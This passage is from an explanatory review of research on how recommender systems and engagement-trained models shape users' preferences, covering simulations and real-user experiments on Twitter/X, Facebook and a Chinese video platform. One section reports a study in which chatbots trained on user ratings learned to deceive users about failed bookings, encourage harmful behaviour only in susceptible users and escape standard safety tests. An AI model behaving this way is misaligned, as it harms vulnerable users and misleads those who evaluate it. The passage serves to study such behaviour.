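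Ordinary myopic learners almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trained only on its immediate reward, and the reward formula stayed the same. But learners in large populations often came to cooperate, especially when copying was frequent. Learners that had been cooperating were in a better position when the outer loop compared scores, so it copied them. A company that keeps whichever version of a myopic recommender has the best retention is running this kind of outer loop.

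Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop compared learners after every step, so the outer loop's longer time horizon cannot fully explain it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation between a learner's successive actions also contributes. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, so it is already receiving the benefit.

This correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow it. If both rows of the table came up equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But a learner that mostly repeats its last move mostly gets −0.5 after defecting and 0 after cooperating, which makes cooperation look better than it is. In 10 of 30 runs, a Q-learner with a discount factor of zero kept cooperating most of the time. The effect depended on a planted first memory and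 a fixed starting state, and without them the learner always came to defect. Still, setting the discount factor to zero doesn't guarantee a myopic system.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service with much the same rules as the later simulation by Farquhar and colleagues. Each of ten types of reader grows more interested in the topics it is shown, and visits more often if it likes them. The recommender is a small network that learns to predict which article a reader will click. In half the trials, an outer loop copied the most accurate of 20 recommenders over the least accurate every ten steps.

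With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, but the readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster, and interests ended up further from where they had started. The readership typically came to consist of a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. Among equally accurate recommenders, those trained with the outer loop caused more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. Apparently only fairly accurate recommenders could exploit the incentive.

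The simulation's rules make readers change under any recommender, so the evidence about learning is the difference that the outer loop made. That difference appeared consistently only when the reader types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

The researchers tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through parallel copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. In the prisoner's dilemma, it reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary myopic learners. It did not help in the news service, where the copies diverge and a recommender that suits one copy's readers may not suit those in the next.

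### Polarising users before pleasing them

Kasirzadeh and Evans gave their learner a long horizon from the start by setting its discount factor to 0.999. It recommends 30 political articles to a user, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. There are five users. The strongly left-wing one clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The moderately left-wing one clicks on 30% of left-wing, 25% of centrist and 10% of right-wing articles. Two right-wing users mirror them, and a centrist clicks on 40% of centrist articles and 20% of the rest.

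The users change according to one rule. Each time a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random "polarisation factor" that is greater than 1 on average, until the chance reaches 75%. Right-wing users respond to left-wing articles in the same way, and the centrist never changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the direction of this effect from research on social media users, but they describe their version as greatly simplified.

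The learner keeps count of how many articles from each source it has shown and how many the user has clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, whereas the neural-network version that industry prefers might settle for a harmless one. With left-wing users, the trained policy went through three phases:

- In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mainly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed what kind of user it had.
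- In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing articles, although the user seldom clicked on them.
- In the second half, it showed mainly left-wing articles to a user who now clicked on them more often.

It did the reverse with right-wing users. It recommended centrist articles to the centrist, whom it could not influence. This is good evidence that the learner had learned how its recommendations affected users and was not just pushing everyone in one direction. The same phases appeared each time the researchers retrained it, and also with users who were not in its training, such as one who clicked on half of all left-wing articles and 5% of the others.

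Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a crude rule that picks sources at random for the first ten articles and then stays with whichever has the best click rate. Surprisingly, the crude rule earned about as many clicks. They find this more concerning, because the learned policy polarised users even though a much safer rule did about as well. However, ten random picks include about three articles from the opposing side, so the crude rule also polarises users by accident. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of polarisation on clicks.

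A rough calculation shows how much depends on the polarisation factor. Take the strongly left-wing user, and suppose that the recommender already knows who she is and counts all clicks equally. If it shows her only left-wing articles, it expects $30\times0.4=12$ clicks. Suppose each right-wing article multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing ones by 1.1. Seven of them bring it to the 75% limit, and the recommender expects

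$$7\times0.1+23\times0.75\approx18$$

clicks, half as many again. Now suppose the factor is 1.02. The first right-wing article loses 0.3 clicks, because she would have been more likely to click on a left-wing one. It raises her chance of clicking on each of the remaining 29 articles by 0.008, which gains only 0.23. The best policy is then to leave her alone. The two cases meet at a factor of about 1.026, so a change of a few percentage points in an assumed number decides whether an ideal learner polarises this user at all.

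### Chatbots that single out susceptible users

The Q-learner first identified the user's type, then either polarised her or did not, depending on that type. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that language models can learn to discriminate between users in a similar way when their reward is a thumbs-up from the user. A chatbot writes its answers instead of choosing them from a catalogue, but a thumbs-up rewards it in training as a click rewards a recommender.

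They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already undergone safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated the conversations. The researchers then trained it to make well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and began the next round with the new version. Other language models played the users. There were four settings:

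- In therapy conversations, users express a strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and reward encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool fails, but the user cannot see this and tends to give a bad rating on hearing of it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- In advice conversations, users are undecided about trying something harmful for the first time. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead.
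- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, perhaps unsurprisingly, since every simulated user rewarded it. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy setting with only 2% of users rewarding encouragement of harmful behaviour. These users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other 98% seemed independent and gave better ratings to sound advice. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and gave the others appropriate answers. It did so even when the backgrounds did not mention gullibility, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

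The model earns the highest reward by treating the two groups differently, because a warning pleases most users while encouragement pleases the susceptible minority. It therefore had two objectives in effect, depending on the user, despite having one reward formula and one set of weights. This makes the behaviour hard to find. When 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 50 conversations has more than a one in three chance of including no susceptible user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also showed no difference between the model trained with that share of susceptible users and the original model.

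Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed in data from ordinary safety training, up to three quarters of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped more. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and began to talk users out of their trips, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filtering model often did not classify this as harmful.

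This behaviour did not require a long horizon. The conversations had one or two exchanges, and when the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the behaviour grew no worse. In the conspiracy example from the theory of influence incentives, influence takes at least three steps to earn a reward, because the user must change first. In the therapy conversations, by contrast, the susceptible user already wants encouragement and rewards it at once. Most of these results therefore concern exploiting wishes that people already have. The advice setting comes closest to changing what someone decides to do, but its simulated users enjoy the harmful action and then rate the chatbot more highly, which the researchers call unrealistic.

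Larger models behaved the same way, including Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2. The experiments included no real users. Williams and colleagues respond that their argument needs only a small minority of users who reward harmful answers, which is plausible for a service with millions of users. They also cite a study with real people that Wen and colleagues carried out at about the same time. It found that training on human ratings can teach a language model to convince evaluators that its wrong answers to factual and coding questions are right. The stakes in that study were lower, and the model had no information about individual evaluators to use in targeting them.

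### Narrowing without any incentive

Recommendations can also change what people consume even when the system is not rewarded for doing so. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues were among the first to show a recommender narrowing what users see by reinforcing its own earlier choices. Most simulations of such feedback loops use ordinary prediction models that learn from past behaviour, with no reward for long-term effects.

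*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) starts from five years of Amazon purchases by 2,191 people. A simulated shopper chooses from the recommender's list with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise she chooses from a set in which 40% of the products are generally popular, 40% come from her own history and 20% are new to her. The simulation regularly retrains the recommender on the resulting purchases.

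The simulation suggested that recommendations make each person's purchases more varied while concentrating purchases overall on fewer products, a combination researchers call the diversity paradox. For example, if a recommender leads a thousand shoppers with different habits to buy the same headphones, each has bought something unusual for them, but their purchases have become more alike.

A few months later, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) revised the same group's finding about individuals, using Amazon purchases by 1,021 people and listening records of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. The group compared diversity across adoption rates at the end of the simulation, as earlier studies had done, but also followed each simulation over time. Final diversity was higher at higher adoption rates, yet at any fixed rate, individual diversity declined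 over time with every recommender tested, on both datasets. For example, if diversity falls from 50 to 40 points at a low adoption rate and from 60 to 50 at a high one, someone who compares only the final values would conclude that following recommendations makes people's choices more varied, although diversity fell in both cases. The adoption rate mainly affected the level of diversity and had little effect on whether it rose or fell over time.

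The result is about consumption, and the simulated users barely have tastes that could change. When a user chooses for herself, the formula scores a product by its general popularity, a bonus for rarity and random noise. Her history affects which products she considers and how much weight popularity gets, but the formula has no term for how much she likes a particular product. Buying a recommended product can add it to her history and make her more likely to buy it again, a simple form of habit. These rules could cause some narrowing whatever the recommender does.

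How researchers measure diversity also matters. The 2025 study used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to describe how evenly a person's purchases are spread over the products in her history. By this measure, someone who buys only dog food and batteries, in equal numbers, gets the same diversity score as someone who buys fifty different products equally often.

### Learning from logs how users change

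In all these simulations, the researchers wrote the users' responses by hand or instructed a language model to produce them. In a 2022 paper on induced preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues proposed using logs to learn how preferences change, so that a company could estimate a recommender's influence before releasing it.

The researchers use a network to estimate a user's current preferences from the items she saw and chose. An assumed choice model turns this estimate into a prediction of her next choice, and training adjusts the network until the predictions match the logged choices. To test a new recommender, they let it pick the next page, draw a choice from the prediction, add both to the user's history and repeat. This forecasts how her preferences would develop under a recommender she has never used.

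The simulations test the method on artificial users because real users' preferences aren't known. Preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between them. An item that matches the user's preferences exactly is worth 1, one at right angles is worth 0 and an opposite one is worth −1. Users' preferences start at around 130 degrees. They tend to drift towards preferences that users expect their future feed to satisfy, judging by what it shows them now. Users also choose much more consistently when their preferences are near 270 degrees than elsewhere, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there.

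The network learned from 7,500 sessions of ten steps each. It estimated preferences almost as well as a method given the true rules for how preferences change, even when the researchers gave the network a somewhat inaccurate choice model.

A recommender trained with RL for long-term engagement drove most users to the region where they were predictable. A myopic recommender moved them in the same direction, but less strongly. Under random recommendations, users drifted the other way, towards 80 degrees. Carroll and colleagues call these drifts natural preference shifts and use them as the baseline. Their ideal baseline was a user who knew all the available content and could choose freely from it, but they used random recommendations because nobody can collect data from such a user.

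To measure how far a recommender departs from a baseline, they ask whether the items a user chose would also have suited the person she would otherwise have been. If $x_t$ is the item chosen at step $t$, $u_t$ her preferences at that point and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ her preferences under the baseline, the distance is

$$D=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[x_t\cdot u_t-x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\big]$$

Suppose a recommender has shifted a user's preferences from 130 to 270 degrees, and she now chooses an item at 270. The item is worth 1 to her now, but by her initial preferences it is worth the cosine of 140 degrees, or −0.77, so this step adds 1.77 to the distance. If her preferences had shifted only to 150 degrees and she had chosen an item there, the step would have added 0.06. A change in preferences therefore adds little to the distance as long as she still chooses items she would have liked under her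 initial preferences.

Carroll and colleagues use two baselines, the user's initial preferences and her natural shifts. The penalised recommenders train on the sum of three scores, which value the chosen items by her current preferences and by each baseline. The table gives the totals per session, averaged over 1,000 simulated sessions:

| Items valued by | Myopic | RL | Penalised myopic | Penalised RL |
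|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural shifts | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

On the sum, RL scored 35% worse than the myopic recommender, which scored 40% worse than penalised RL. But RL achieved 31% more engagement than the myopic recommender, and penalised RL had the lowest engagement of the four. Penalised RL came first on the sum partly because it was trained to maximise it.

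The penalty reduced the RL recommender's engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company would probably disagree, given that Kuaishou presented a rise of less than 0.5% in time spent on its main app as a success. The penalised RL recommender's engagement was only about 8% lower than the ordinary myopic recommender's, so a company that has never used RL for long-term engagement would give up much less than one that already depends on it. Adding the penalty to the myopic recommender slightly raised engagement, although the researchers describe that version's behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

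Penalised RL also served users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), a mild form of reward lock-in. Carroll and colleagues say they would not want a system that tries to keep preferences fixed. But their penalty applies to every departure from the two baselines, so it would also discourage a recommender from helping someone develop a new interest she would be glad to have.

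A real company could not observe its users' preferences directly, so it would have to train and test its recommender inside the learned model. The researchers tried this too. Penalised RL trained this way had a true sum of 15.52, and the learned model's estimate was 15.15. Ordinary RL had a true sum of 3.36, but the estimate was 7.17. The estimates ranked the two correctly, which would be enough for choosing between them. But the estimate for ordinary RL, which influenced people most, was more than twice the true sum, so a company relying on it could underestimate the harm. One likely reason for the error is that the logged sessions came mostly from random or nearly random recommendations, so they contained few examples of a recommender pushing steadily in one direction.

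Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that RL would act on its incentive, and that real users' preferences probably change in more complicated ways. With real logs, the method would no longer need a hand-written rule for how preferences change, but would still need the assumed choice model. A company could check the network's predictions against what people choose, but not the estimated preferences behind those predictions, because different preferences can lead to the same choices.

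## Experiments with real users

Experiments with real users can measure how recommendations change people, which researchers have to decide in advance in a simulation. This works as long as the people or items they compare differ only in the recommendations. Some experiments record behaviour, such as time spent in an app. Others ask people how much they liked something, what they want to see or what they think about politics. Behaviour is the easiest to record at scale but hard to interpret, as a campaign against late-night viewing in China shows.

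### A campaign to send people to bed

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms worked with 28 celebrities to make short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. The platform promoted the videos to a random tenth of its users from 29 April to 6 May. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 users from that group with 100,000 other users, all of whom had used the app on the first day.

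The platform's recommender ranks videos by a score that combines predictions of viewing time, likes, shares and other responses. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a constant $b$ to the score of every reminder video for users in the treatment group:

$$\text{Score}=f(\text{user},\text{video},\text{context})+b$$

The boost made a reminder more likely to appear in a user's feed but did not guarantee it, and it ended for that user once one had appeared. The average user gets about 400 videos a day, so the campaign directly changed at most one recommendation in 400.

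The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. While it ran, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. Part of the increase remained after the boost had ended:

| Week | Night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 6 weeks later | +4.8% | +0.9% |
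| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | No detectable effect |

The weekly figures count each person once, so they differ slightly from the daily ones. The lasting rise in night use is well established, since it is statistically significant in all eight later weeks. The evidence for a lasting rise in total use is weaker. After the campaign, that rise is significant at the usual 5% level only in the third, fourth and fifth weeks.

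These averages include many people who never saw a reminder. About 18.5% of the treatment group saw one, compared with 2.3% of the control group, who came across one without the boost. If the campaign affected people only by putting a reminder in their feed, the whole difference in use comes from the 16.2% who saw one because of the boost. Dividing the average effects by that share gives a rise of about 13.5% in their total use and a near doubling of their night use. Luo and colleagues describe these effects as unusually large for so small a change to the feed, a single video that typically lasted less than thirty seconds.

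Several checks suggest that the platform ran the experiment as planned. Among people who never opened the app at night during the campaign, both groups were about equally likely to see a reminder and used the app equally. Viewing of live broadcasts, which the boosted ranking does not cover, did not change either. Among people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group. This difference could easily be chance, but the reminders may have worked as intended on a few people.

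### Why the researchers see preference discovery

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It seldom showed those users such videos, so it collected little evidence of this preference, much as the two-topic learner stopped learning about topic B. The boost forced the system to explore. Users responded well to the celebrities, though not to their advice, and the system began to recommend related videos.

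Their model also explains why ordinary use had not corrected the error. A user's ideal share of celebrity content is $\theta$, and the system's estimate of it is $m_0$. New evidence changes the estimate to

$$m=(1-\omega)m_0+\omega\theta$$

where $\omega$ is the weight of the evidence. Changing the recommendations is costly, so the system does it only if the estimate moves by more than some threshold.

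Suppose $\theta$ is 0.9, $m_0$ is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.1. Ordinary clicks carry little information about celebrity videos ($\omega=0.2$) because the user sees few of them. They raise the estimate only to 0.58, a change smaller than the threshold, so the feed doesn't change. Responses during the campaign carry more information ($\omega=0.5$) and raise the estimate to 0.7, which is enough to change the feed. The model scores the match between feed and user as $1-(\theta-\lambda)^2$, where $\lambda$ is the share of celebrity content shown. The match improves from 0.84 to 0.96, and the user watches more even after the boost has ended.

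The feed itself changed after the campaign, as it should have if this account is right. Over the following eight weeks, the share of recommendations going to games was 3.9% larger in the treatment group than in the control group. The share for anime was 2.5% larger and for sports 1.3% larger, while the shares for books, cars and current affairs were smaller by 2.4%, 1.8% and 1.3%. The absolute changes are small. Games, for example, rose from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%. Categories generally gained more if they had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in celebrity fans' feeds before the experiment.

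The reminders might instead have worked as advertisements for celebrities, changing users' preferences rather than the system's estimates of them. To test this, Luo and colleagues looked at the share of recommended videos in each category that people played. Advertising should have raised this share most for celebrity-related videos, but it rose in almost every category, with no clear relation to celebrity content. The researchers think the system had become better at choosing videos within each category.

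They also expected the system to learn most about users whose interest in celebrities was uncertain. They divided users into fifths by how much celebrity content the system had recommended to them before the campaign. The share of celebrity content rose by 1.1% in the second-highest fifth, 1.7% in the third-highest and 0.6% in the two lowest, and did not rise in the highest. This pattern fits the prediction, but none of the differences from the highest fifth is statistically significant.

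### Could the campaign have changed what people want?

Luo and colleagues accept that they cannot fully rule out that the celebrities strengthened people's attachment to the platform as a whole, which would also make users play more videos of every kind. But they point out that live viewing did not rise.

A new habit is harder to rule out as an explanation. Someone who stays up watching videos for a week may find it easier to stay up the week after. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would make people repeat their old viewing patterns, not shift the feed towards particular categories. But the recommender takes the time of day into account, and the treatment group was using the app more at night. If people prefer games to books at 3 a.m., games would take up more of their feed without any change in the system's estimate of their tastes. It is also odd that the share of celebrity entertainment,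 the taste the system had supposedly discovered, was only 0.6% higher in the later weeks.

The model can't settle the matter because it assumes $\theta$ is fixed. The system's estimate would also have risen if the reminders had increased people's liking for celebrity videos. After the campaign, the platform used the same scoring rule for both groups, but their viewing histories differed, so they still received different feeds. The platform could have given a random half of the treatment group a recommender that didn't use their activity from the campaign week. If those people had kept watching late at night as much as the other half, their tastes or habits had probably changed.

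Preference discovery is therefore a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't rule out preference shaping. Nobody asked the users whether they were glad to have stayed up, and Luo and colleagues leave the effect on their welfare as an open question. Even if the system did discover what people would watch at 3 a.m., that may differ from what they would choose for themselves the next morning. The platform also failed to predict the effect of its own campaign, although it knew how its recommender worked and had set the size of the boost.

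### Ratings that move towards the prediction

A service can avoid some of these problems by asking people how much they liked an item, but a recommendation can also influence their answer. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues showed the same episode of a little-known television comedy to 206 people who had not seen it before. Before rating it, most participants read a made-up prediction, attributed to a recommender system, that they would give it either 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of 5. Some participants read that the system was still in early development, and a control group saw no prediction.

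In a second experiment, the team used a real recommender and shifted its predictions up or down. A third experiment tested shifts of different sizes on each participant. The later journal article, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), reports strong evidence that viewers' ratings moved towards the displayed rating. The effect grew in proportion to the shift. It also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, which suggests that they weren't just repeating the number they had seen.

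It is less clear whether people enjoyed the programme more or only gave it a higher number. Jesse Bockstedt, one of the researchers, explains in Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game* that the bias is larger when people answer in the same format as the prediction, and can shrink when they see a percentage but answer in words such as "loved it" or "hated it". At least part of the effect seems to arise when people turn an opinion into a number. The experiments measured ratings given just after viewing, so they don't show whether anyone's taste in television had changed a month later.

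Even a temporary effect on ratings matters if the recommender learns from them. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), call it "preference pollution" when recommendations influence the ratings people give afterwards. Suppose a system predicts four stars for a film that a viewer would otherwise have given three, and the prediction leads her to give it 3.4. The error now appears to be 0.6 stars instead of a full star, so the system looks more accurate than it is. It also records 3.4 as her true opinion and will probably overestimate how much she will like similar films. A service that replaced clicks with star ratings would still have this kind of feedback loop.

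### What Twitter users wanted to see

Ratings of single programmes are weak evidence of whether a whole feed serves people well. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked 806 Twitter users about two versions of their feed. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, with the two feeds mixed in random order.

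The table compares tweets from the engagement-based feed with those from the chronological one. It gives the differences in standard deviations of the answers about the chronological feed.

| Participants' answers | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
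| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's internal A/B tests found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. Yet participants in Milli and colleagues' own study wanted the tweets in that feed only slightly more than those in the chronological feed, and they wanted its political tweets less. Kleinberg and colleagues modelled this kind of gap between behaviour and considered wishes by treating each user as two selves.

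The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets by choosing the ten that each person most wanted to see. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. This feed contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement-based one. However, most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Its effect on readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly from the engagement-based feed's.

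Following people's stated wishes could therefore give them a calmer but more one-sided feed. Milli and colleagues found that they could reduce this problem by choosing less hostile tweets when a person wanted several equally. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform choosing from far more tweets might get a different result.

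The study compares tweets and readers' immediate reactions to them. No participant used either feed for weeks, and Milli and colleagues say that the changes in readers' opinions of each side may not have lasted. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats. Past recommendations may have influenced even the chronological feed that served as the baseline, because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

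### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Twitter became X in July 2023. That summer, a team of academics tested, without the company's cooperation, whether its feed changes people's opinions over a longer period. They randomly assigned active users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). They paid participants to stay on their assigned feed, and 4,965 people completed the experiment.

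About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest the chronological one. The researchers could therefore run two comparisons at once. Among the chronological users, they compared those who switched to the algorithm with those who stayed. Among the algorithm's users, they compared those who switched it off with those who kept it. The effects are again in standard deviations:

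| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every measure except affective polarisation, which is the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one. Switching it off had no statistically significant effect on any of the measures. Of those who switched to the algorithm, 25.2% considered the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents,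 and Democrats' views barely changed.

Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the first 100 posts in the algorithmic feed and 14.6% in the chronological one. Posts from political activists were more common in the algorithmic feed, and posts from news organisations were less than half as common there.

People who switched to the algorithm also began to follow more conservative activists. A chronological feed still shows posts from the activists a person follows, and Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect. The share of conservative posts in chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had stayed away from it. This comparison uses data from only a small part of the sample.

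Switching the algorithm off did not reverse its apparent effect on opinions. The reported figures imply that switching it off changed all political views combined by roughly −0.03 to +0.06 (95% range), which excludes a reversal as large as the 0.12 increase from switching it on. But nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and later off again. The people who switched it off were already using it when the experiment began, and the experiment cannot show how it had affected them before then.

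The two groups might also differ in ways that explain the result. Users have to actively choose the chronological feed, and those who had were older on average and more likely to have a college education. Gauthier and colleagues found similar effects after adjusting for such differences, but they accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still contribute to the result.

Because the users who switched were chosen at random, this is direct evidence that a feed can shape what people think. It is less certain that the feed changed what people want to read. Users may have followed the activists because the algorithm helped them discover accounts they would have liked anyway. The experiment tested X's entire algorithm as of mid-2023, including any decisions by its owner about what to promote, so it does not show how much of the effect comes from ranking posts by engagement.

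### Why other experiments found no effect

Results from Meta seemed at first to show that feed algorithms have no such effect. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023) moved Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic to the chronological feed around the 2020 US election. The change altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms. As Gauthier and colleagues recount, it had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. In a related experiment on reshared posts, the same team also found no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions.

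Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party up or down in X's algorithmic feed. This influenced affective polarisation. Liu and colleagues (2025) found only limited polarisation after people briefly used a video site that resembled YouTube.

| Experiment | Change to what people saw | Effect on attitudes |
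|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, on | Chronological to algorithmic feed on X | More conservative views, no change in affective polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues, off | Algorithmic to chronological feed on X | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithmic to chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile and anti-democratic posts moved up or down on X | Change in affective polarisation |
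| Liu and colleagues | Recommendations on a YouTube-like site | Limited polarisation in the short term |
| Milli and colleagues | Single tweets from two Twitter feeds | Worse opinion of political opponents just after reading |

The results in the table conflict less than they seem to. Switching off the algorithm had no detectable effect in either the Meta experiment or on X. The Meta experiment could not measure the effect of starting to use the algorithm. If Facebook's algorithm had already influenced which accounts and pages people followed, a chronological feed would have kept showing them much of the same material. This explanation has not been tested on Facebook, where the feed and the owner's aims may also differ from X's.

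The results also depend on which outcome is measured. Party loyalty and dislike of the other party are long-standing attitudes, and Gauthier and colleagues think they are less likely to change in a few weeks than opinions on current news. The criminal investigations of Trump were still a fresh topic in 2023, so people may have been more willing to adopt a view of them from their feed. But Piccardi and colleagues did change affective polarisation, by altering the position of only the posts that were likely to affect it. Replacing a whole algorithm changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out.

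Timing may also explain why the results differ. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt immediately after each tweet. Gauthier and colleagues asked after seven weeks, and the Meta team measured attitudes between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. A tweet could make someone think worse of her opponents for a few minutes without any lasting effect. Or the effect could build up over years of use, too slowly to detect in seven weeks or even three months.

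Leaving a platform is a larger change, because it also cuts people off from the accounts they chose to follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarised. In another, deactivation before the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump, though the result fell short of the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance. These experiments measure the effect of the whole service, not just the recommender.

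### Effects that individual assignment misses

All these experiments change the feed for some people and leave the rest of the platform unchanged. When a few thousand X users switch to a chronological feed, the people who write posts don't notice. They still get more likes for whatever the algorithm promotes, so they keep writing it, and their posts appear in both feeds. Comparing the two feeds therefore can't show whether the algorithm has made everyone's posts angrier.

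Milli and colleagues therefore think that the long-term effect of engagement ranking on anger and hostility in tweets could be larger than their estimates. The Meta experiment has the same limitation. It tests what happens when one person leaves the algorithmic feed, and the result could be different if a whole country left. Researchers could get closer to the answer by changing the feed for whole regions or communities at once, but people in one region also read posts from other regions.

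A recommender trained on data from all users can also spread an experiment's effects from the treatment group to the control group. The platform in the sleep-reminder campaign trains its system this way. When people in the treatment group watched more celebrity videos, those videos may have gained higher scores for the control group too. This would make the two groups more alike, so Luo and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound on how far the system adapted. They expect the spillover to be small because only a tenth of users were in the treatment group and each person's recommendations depend mainly on their own history.

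### Long-horizon learning remains untested

None of these experiments isolates the effect of RL with a long horizon. Luo and colleagues describe a recommender that ranks videos by a weighted sum of predicted responses. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet. The political experiments compare such feeds with a chronological feed or a rearranged version of the same feed. They can show that ordinary engagement ranking affects people, but not whether a system that also counts next month's engagement would affect them more.

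YouTube's test of SlateQ compared a long horizon with a short one, but the published result covers only engagement. To find out whether a longer horizon changes users' tastes and opinions more, a platform would need to repeat the comparison and measure those too.

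## Audits, internal documents and trial evidence

Randomised experiments on feeds need thousands of volunteers or the platform's help. Researchers with neither can audit a recommender by using the service as a customer would and recording what it shows. Many audits rely on automated accounts, often called bots or sock puppets. A program registers an account with a chosen age and country, watches videos by a fixed rule and logs each recommendation. Unlike a human volunteer, it can repeat exactly the same behaviour in several accounts at once.

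Other researchers ask real users to donate their data, either by installing a browser extension or by sending in the history they download from a platform. Donated data show what these users received, but the system's choices are mixed with the users' own, and people who volunteer their data may not be typical.

Because bots have no tastes or opinions, audits that use them can show how a feed changes in response to what an account watches, but not whether the feed would change a person's tastes or opinions.

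### Bots that copy real viewers

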